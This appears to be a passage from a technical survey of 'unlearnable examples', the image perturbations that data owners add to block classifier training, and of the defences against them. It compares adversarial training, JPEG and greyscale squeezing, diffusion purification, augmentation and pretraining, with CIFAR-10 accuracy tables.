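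Even noise that made the owner's images useless for training would only leave the developer with the same model as if the owner had published nothing. On CIFAR-10, losing four fifths of the images lowers accuracy by roughly 7 to 10 points. The owner can do more harm only if her noise also interferes with learning from the clean images, as autoregressive noise did when just 5% of the data stayed clean. Her position is stronger if she owns nearly all the examples of one class, such as photographs of her own face, but every picture that a friend posts weakens it.

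### Training on the worst nearby image

When every image is perturbed, a filter such as Reject On Negative Impact has no clean images to keep. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), Tao, Feng and colleagues proposed keeping the perturbed images and using adversarial training.

Their argument is short. If the attacker moved no colour value by more than $\varepsilon$, the original image lies within $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned one. Adversarial training searches that neighbourhood for the image with the highest loss, and the original is one of the candidates. The loss it finds is therefore at least as high as the loss on the original:

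$$R_{\text{clean}}(f) \;\le\; R_{\text{worst}}(f).$$

Here $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss of a classifier $f$ on clean data, and $R_{\text{worst}}$ is its average worst-case loss around the poisoned data. The developer lowers an upper bound on $R_{\text{clean}}$ when she lowers $R_{\text{worst}}$, and she does not need to know how the attacker made the noise.

The bound fails if the defender searches a smaller neighbourhood than the attacker used. It is also weak when the worst-case loss is high, and adversarially trained networks typically misclassify about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images. In experiments, the defence does much better than the bound guarantees.

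Tao and colleagues analysed a model that shows why the defence works and how much it reduces accuracy. Each input has one strong feature, which averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and many weak features, which average 0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier is right 92% of the time, and one that uses only the strong feature is right 84% of the time.

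If the attacker may move each value by up to 0.02, she can reverse the weak features, changing their average from 0.01 to −0.01. The best classifier for the altered data then gets only half of the clean inputs right. Adversarial training with the same limit produces a classifier that ignores the weak features, because an opponent could reverse any of them, and accuracy rises to 84%. If the attacker instead triples the weak features to 0.03, the classifier relies on them too much and accuracy falls to 90%. Adversarial training then raises it to 92%.

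Tao and colleagues found a similar cost on CIFAR-10. These are a ResNet-18's accuracies on clean test images, with noise of up to 8/255 on every training image:

| Training method | Clean data | DeepConfuse | Adversarial, class-targeted | Random, one pattern per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 10.1% |
| Random noise added to each image | 94.3% | 17.1% | 17.3% | 27.6% |
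| Adversarial | 85.2% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 84.6% |
| A gentler adversarial variant | 87.4% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 87.8% |

Adversarial training almost erased the damage, but accuracy was still 7 to 9 percentage points lower than with ordinary training on clean data. Random noise did not work as a substitute for searching for the worst-case perturbation. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Tao and colleagues also found that adding clean images to the poisoned ones improved both ordinary and adversarial training. They recommend combining adversarial training with added clean data.

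### Noise designed for adversarial training

The developer can often pay less than this, because she does not have to search as far as the attacker moved the pixels. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, varied the developer's limit while keeping the owner's at 8/255. The last column shows their own noise, which they designed to withstand adversarial training:

| Developer's limit | Clean data | Error-minimising | Adversarial | Neural tangent (NTGA) | Robust |
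|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.7% | 13.2% | 22.5% | 16.3% | 27.1% |
| 1/255 | 93.7% | 22.1% | 92.2% | 41.5% | 28.2% |
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 90.5% | 85.1% | 30.7% |
| 3/255 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 89.4% | 35.8% |
| 4/255 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 48.2% |

A limit of 1/255 is enough to defeat adversarial noise and lowers accuracy on clean data by one point. Error-minimising noise remains effective on CIFAR-10 until the limit reaches about 3/255, but a smaller limit defeats it on larger photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, a limit of 1/255 raised the accuracy of models trained on data with error-minimising noise from 1% to 75%, close to the 76% that the same training achieved on clean data.

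Fu and colleagues explain the failure by looking at the training loss. Adversarial training raises the loss that error-minimising noise had lowered, and the network goes back to learning from the picture. Their robust noise minimises the loss that remains after the developer's perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \;\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\rho_u}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\; \max_{\lVert a_i\rVert_\infty\le\rho_a} L\bigl(f_\theta(t(x_i+\delta_i)+a_i),\,y_i\bigr).$$

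The search over $a_i$, with limit $\rho_a$, simulates the developer's adversarial training. The search over $\delta_i$ finds noise, with limit $\rho_u$, that still keeps the loss low, and the outermost minimisation trains the surrogate. The average over $t$ covers random crops and flips. The noise was useless without this average. When the developer's limit was 2/255, the network reached 92% accuracy without the average and 31% with it.

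Robust noise cannot work if the developer searches at least as far as the owner moved the pixels, because she can then choose $a_i = -\delta_i$ and recover the original image. The bound by Tao and colleagues rests on the same reasoning. The owner therefore needs a larger limit than the developer, but the owner has to choose first and keep the noise small enough to hide. Fu and colleagues tested developer limits only up to half the owner's, and accuracy had already climbed to 48%. The noise also transferred unevenly between architectures. A DenseNet-121 adversarially trained with a limit of 4/255 reached 81% accuracy when its training data carried the robust noise, compared with 83% when the data was clean.

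Adversarial training also weakens the protection when an owner adds noise to only part of a dataset. When four fifths of CIFAR-10 carried error-minimising noise and the developer trained adversarially with a perturbation limit of 2/255, the network scored 91%, compared with 83% when trained on the clean fifth alone, so the supposedly unlearnable images added eight points. Robust noise eliminated this gain at 2/255 but not at 4/255, where the network scored 88% with the protected images and 79% without them.

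### Greyscale, compression and purification

Some defences process the images once, before ordinary training. Converting an image to greyscale, for example, replaces each pixel's three colour values with a single brightness, usually 0.299 times the red value plus 0.587 times the green and 0.114 times the blue. If the noise raises red by 8 steps and lowers green by 4, the brightness changes by only 0.04 of a step, so the perturbation almost disappears.

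JPEG compression removes faint, fine textures. It splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern. The rounding is usually coarsest for the finest patterns, so a faint texture rounds to zero. Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed greyscale conversion and JPEG compression as a defence in 2023, calling it "image shortcut squeezing".

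Purification uses a generative model to remove the perturbation. A diffusion model, for example, learns to remove random noise from images, so the developer can add enough noise to mask the perturbation and then have the model restore the picture. Wang and colleagues note that such methods need complex networks and a lot of extra data. LightShed instead trains on poisoned pictures that the developer makes.

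*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* compares these defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Its own noise is in the last column:

| Defence | Error-minimising | Adversarial | Autoregressive | Robust | Dual-branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 31% | 12% | 26% | 13% |
| Adversarial training | 70% | 83% | 84% | 59% | 25% |
| Greyscale | 89% | 21% | 39% | 66% | 10% |
| JPEG | 79% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 29% |
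| Strong augmentation | 82% | 66% | 46% | 43% | 20% |
| Diffusion purification | 82% | 86% | 87% | 82% | 57% |

Converting images to greyscale almost completely undid error-minimising noise but had no effect on adversarial noise, so a developer who relied on it would need to know which kind of noise she faced. JPEG compression and purification worked on all four older kinds, including autoregressive noise, which the projection method had failed to undo.

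JPEG compression gave nearly the same result whatever the noise, probably because the loss of picture detail limits accuracy. In tests by Li and colleagues, a pretrained network scored 84% on clean uncompressed images, 83% after light compression (quality 90 out of 100) and 74% after very heavy compression (quality 10).

### Augmentation that seeks out the noise

Routine crops and flips barely disturb most of this noise. UEraser, another defence from 2023, uses much stronger changes, including swapped colour channels and uneven shifts in brightness. It makes several altered copies of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Copies in which the noise still works have a low loss, so the copy with the highest loss tends to be one in which the noise no longer works.

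Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to find the best changes automatically:

1. Train a network on the protected images until it relies on the noise, then freeze it.
2. Combine up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and colour changes, and adjust the mixture by gradient ascent to raise the frozen network's loss. Two penalties keep the picture recognisable.
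3. Train a new network for 200 passes. During the first 50, use the altered copy of each image with the highest loss, as in UEraser. After that, make only one copy.

Step 3 was essential. When the new network trained on a single altered copy from the start, it still learned the noise and scored about 25% on clean test images.

They learned the mixture on images with error-minimising noise and also applied it to other kinds. The comparison includes random choices from the same set of operations, and UEraser as implemented in APBench, a public benchmark of availability attacks and defences:

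| Noise | Learned mixture | Random choice | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Error-minimising | 80.0% | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| Neural tangent (NTGA) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 90.2% |
| DeepConfuse | 70.3% | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| Autoregressive | 22.1% | 48.0% | 89.4% |

The learned mixture was specialised to the noise it was trained on. When Dang and colleagues relearned it on NTGA's images, accuracy with that noise rose to 85.9%, but UEraser still did better. On this evidence UEraser, the older defence, is the safer choice, although it loses three or four points of accuracy if the data turn out to be clean. Applying its operations in a bad order also lowered its accuracy on error-minimising noise from 84% to 69%.

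The "strong augmentation" row in the previous table appears to be the same defence, but it shows only 46% for autoregressive noise, while Dang and colleagues measured 89%. The earlier comparison used 80 training passes per network, and theirs used 200. UEraser needs long training, so this may account for much of the gap, and other defences may look weak in attack papers for the same reason.

Owners can counter augmentation by accounting for it when they design the noise, as Fu and colleagues did with crops and flips. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists ARMOR, a 2025 method, as built mainly to withstand augmentation.

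### Adding a second pattern in the colours

The dual-branch method is meant to survive both greyscale conversion and JPEG compression. It adds pixel noise of up to 8/255 that pushes each image towards a fixed wrong class, much like class-targeted adversarial poisoning. It also adds a separate constant to each of the red, green and blue channels, using the same three constants for every image in a class. An optimiser computes both patterns using five saved versions of a trained network.

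Each pattern withstands the countermeasure that weakens the other. With the pixel noise alone, the victim scored 10% after greyscale but 81% after JPEG. With the colour shift alone, it scored 64% after greyscale but 32% after JPEG, which preserves the average colour of a block fairly well. With both patterns, it scored 12% after greyscale and 31% after JPEG.

The comparison with older noise is not quite even, though, because the 8/255 limit applies only to the pixel noise, while general measures of visual similarity constrain the colour shift. The total change can therefore exceed 8/255, and the bound then no longer applies to adversarial training with that limit. This may explain part of the method's resistance.

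A developer who knows about the colour shift can also remove it. If she rescales each colour channel of an image to a standard average and spread, a constant shift cancels out, and JPEG compression can then weaken the pixel noise. This combination raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 13% to 68%, so most of the protection was gone. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* presents the result as a sign of robustness because accuracy reached about 80% with older noise.

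### Starting from a trained network

Pretraining makes the noise less effective, even if the developer doesn't know that anyone has tampered with the data. Li and colleagues traced the cause by replacing the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 with untrained ones, a few at a time. The more layers they replaced, the better the noise worked.

They also measured how far training moved the weights. On images with error-minimising noise, the weights of an untrained network changed little, because the noise soon left almost no error to correct. The weights of a pretrained network changed about as much as they did on clean images, and its test accuracy rose along with its training accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that pretrained features already connect pictures with objects, so the network can match pictures to labels without the shortcut.

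Part of this resistance may come from how they trained. Their pretrained network reached only 84% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, about ten points less than networks trained from scratch in other studies. They changed the weights in small steps, which probably kept the network close to its original features. Tests by Wang and colleagues on NTGA showed that freezing the early layers has a similar effect. With autoregressive noise, freezing raised accuracy from 14% to 79%, and it lowered accuracy on clean data by only three points.

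Designing the noise on a pretrained surrogate helped the attack only a little, lowering accuracy from 62% to 60% for error-minimising noise and from 74% to 56% for robust noise. BAIT, which trains the noise to override the picture, lowered it to 14%. It starts with wrong classes that the network easily confuses with the right one, then uses random ones, and ends with the least similar. Accuracy was 24% with the first stage alone and 21% with the first two.

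BAIT also kept accuracy between 10% and 23% on networks pretrained on other small image collections. It withstood moderate JPEG compression, with accuracy of 17% at quality 50 and 27% at quality 20. At quality 10, accuracy rose to 68%, close to the 74% for clean images compressed to the same quality.

Wang and colleagues are more cautious about noise designed for particular pretrained weights, because in their tests it transferred poorly to networks with other weights. Their alternative makes the altered image resemble a natural one in the early layers, so that these layers pass the perturbation on to deeper layers, where it takes effect.

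### Noise that cannot be updated

Once pictures are public, the owner cannot improve the noise in copies that others have saved, while a developer can try every method that appears later. Zhang and colleagues say that claims of protection fail most often here, because surviving today's routine processing is little evidence that the noise will survive an opponent who studies it. The history of these methods supports this view. Someone who posted photographs with error-minimising noise in 2021 might have expected a network to learn almost nothing from them, but two years later converting the pictures to greyscale was enough to restore accuracy to 89%. Robust noise from 2022 withstood adversarial training but then failed against JPEG compression.

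This is mainly a problem for owners, who want their pictures to stay useless for training for years. A saboteur who wants a particular model to fail on release only has to defeat the defences its developer uses at the time.

There is also little evidence from outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues list 48 methods for unlearnable data and report that three were tested on external systems or users and none has had sustained use. They suggest measuring how much extra data, computation or other effort a developer needs to recover a usable model. That would be a more realistic standard than complete prevention, although JPEG compression counters most of the noise in the comparison above with little effort.

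### A guarantee for the owner

Testing an attack against known defences cannot rule out a better defence. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) therefore offers a certificate, an upper limit on the clean test accuracy that a network can reach. Wang and colleagues derive it using parametric smoothing. The data owner repeatedly adds random noise to the parameters of a surrogate network and measures the accuracy of the resulting networks. She can then calculate a limit for all networks whose parameters lie within a certain distance of the surrogate's.

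The certificate does not cover networks whose parameters lie outside the certified region. A different architecture has different parameters, and pretraining or adversarial training may produce parameters well outside that region. No certificate could cover every network, because a developer may already have one that learned the same classes from clean pictures. Zhang and colleagues therefore class the method as assuming knowledge of the model it protects against. Owners who post pictures online rarely have that knowledge.

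Adversarial training gives the developer a bound that applies to every classifier, not only linear ones. Like the certified defences for linear models, this bound needs a limit on what the attacker can do. The owner can get around it only by changing the pictures more than the developer allowed for, which also makes the changes easier to see.
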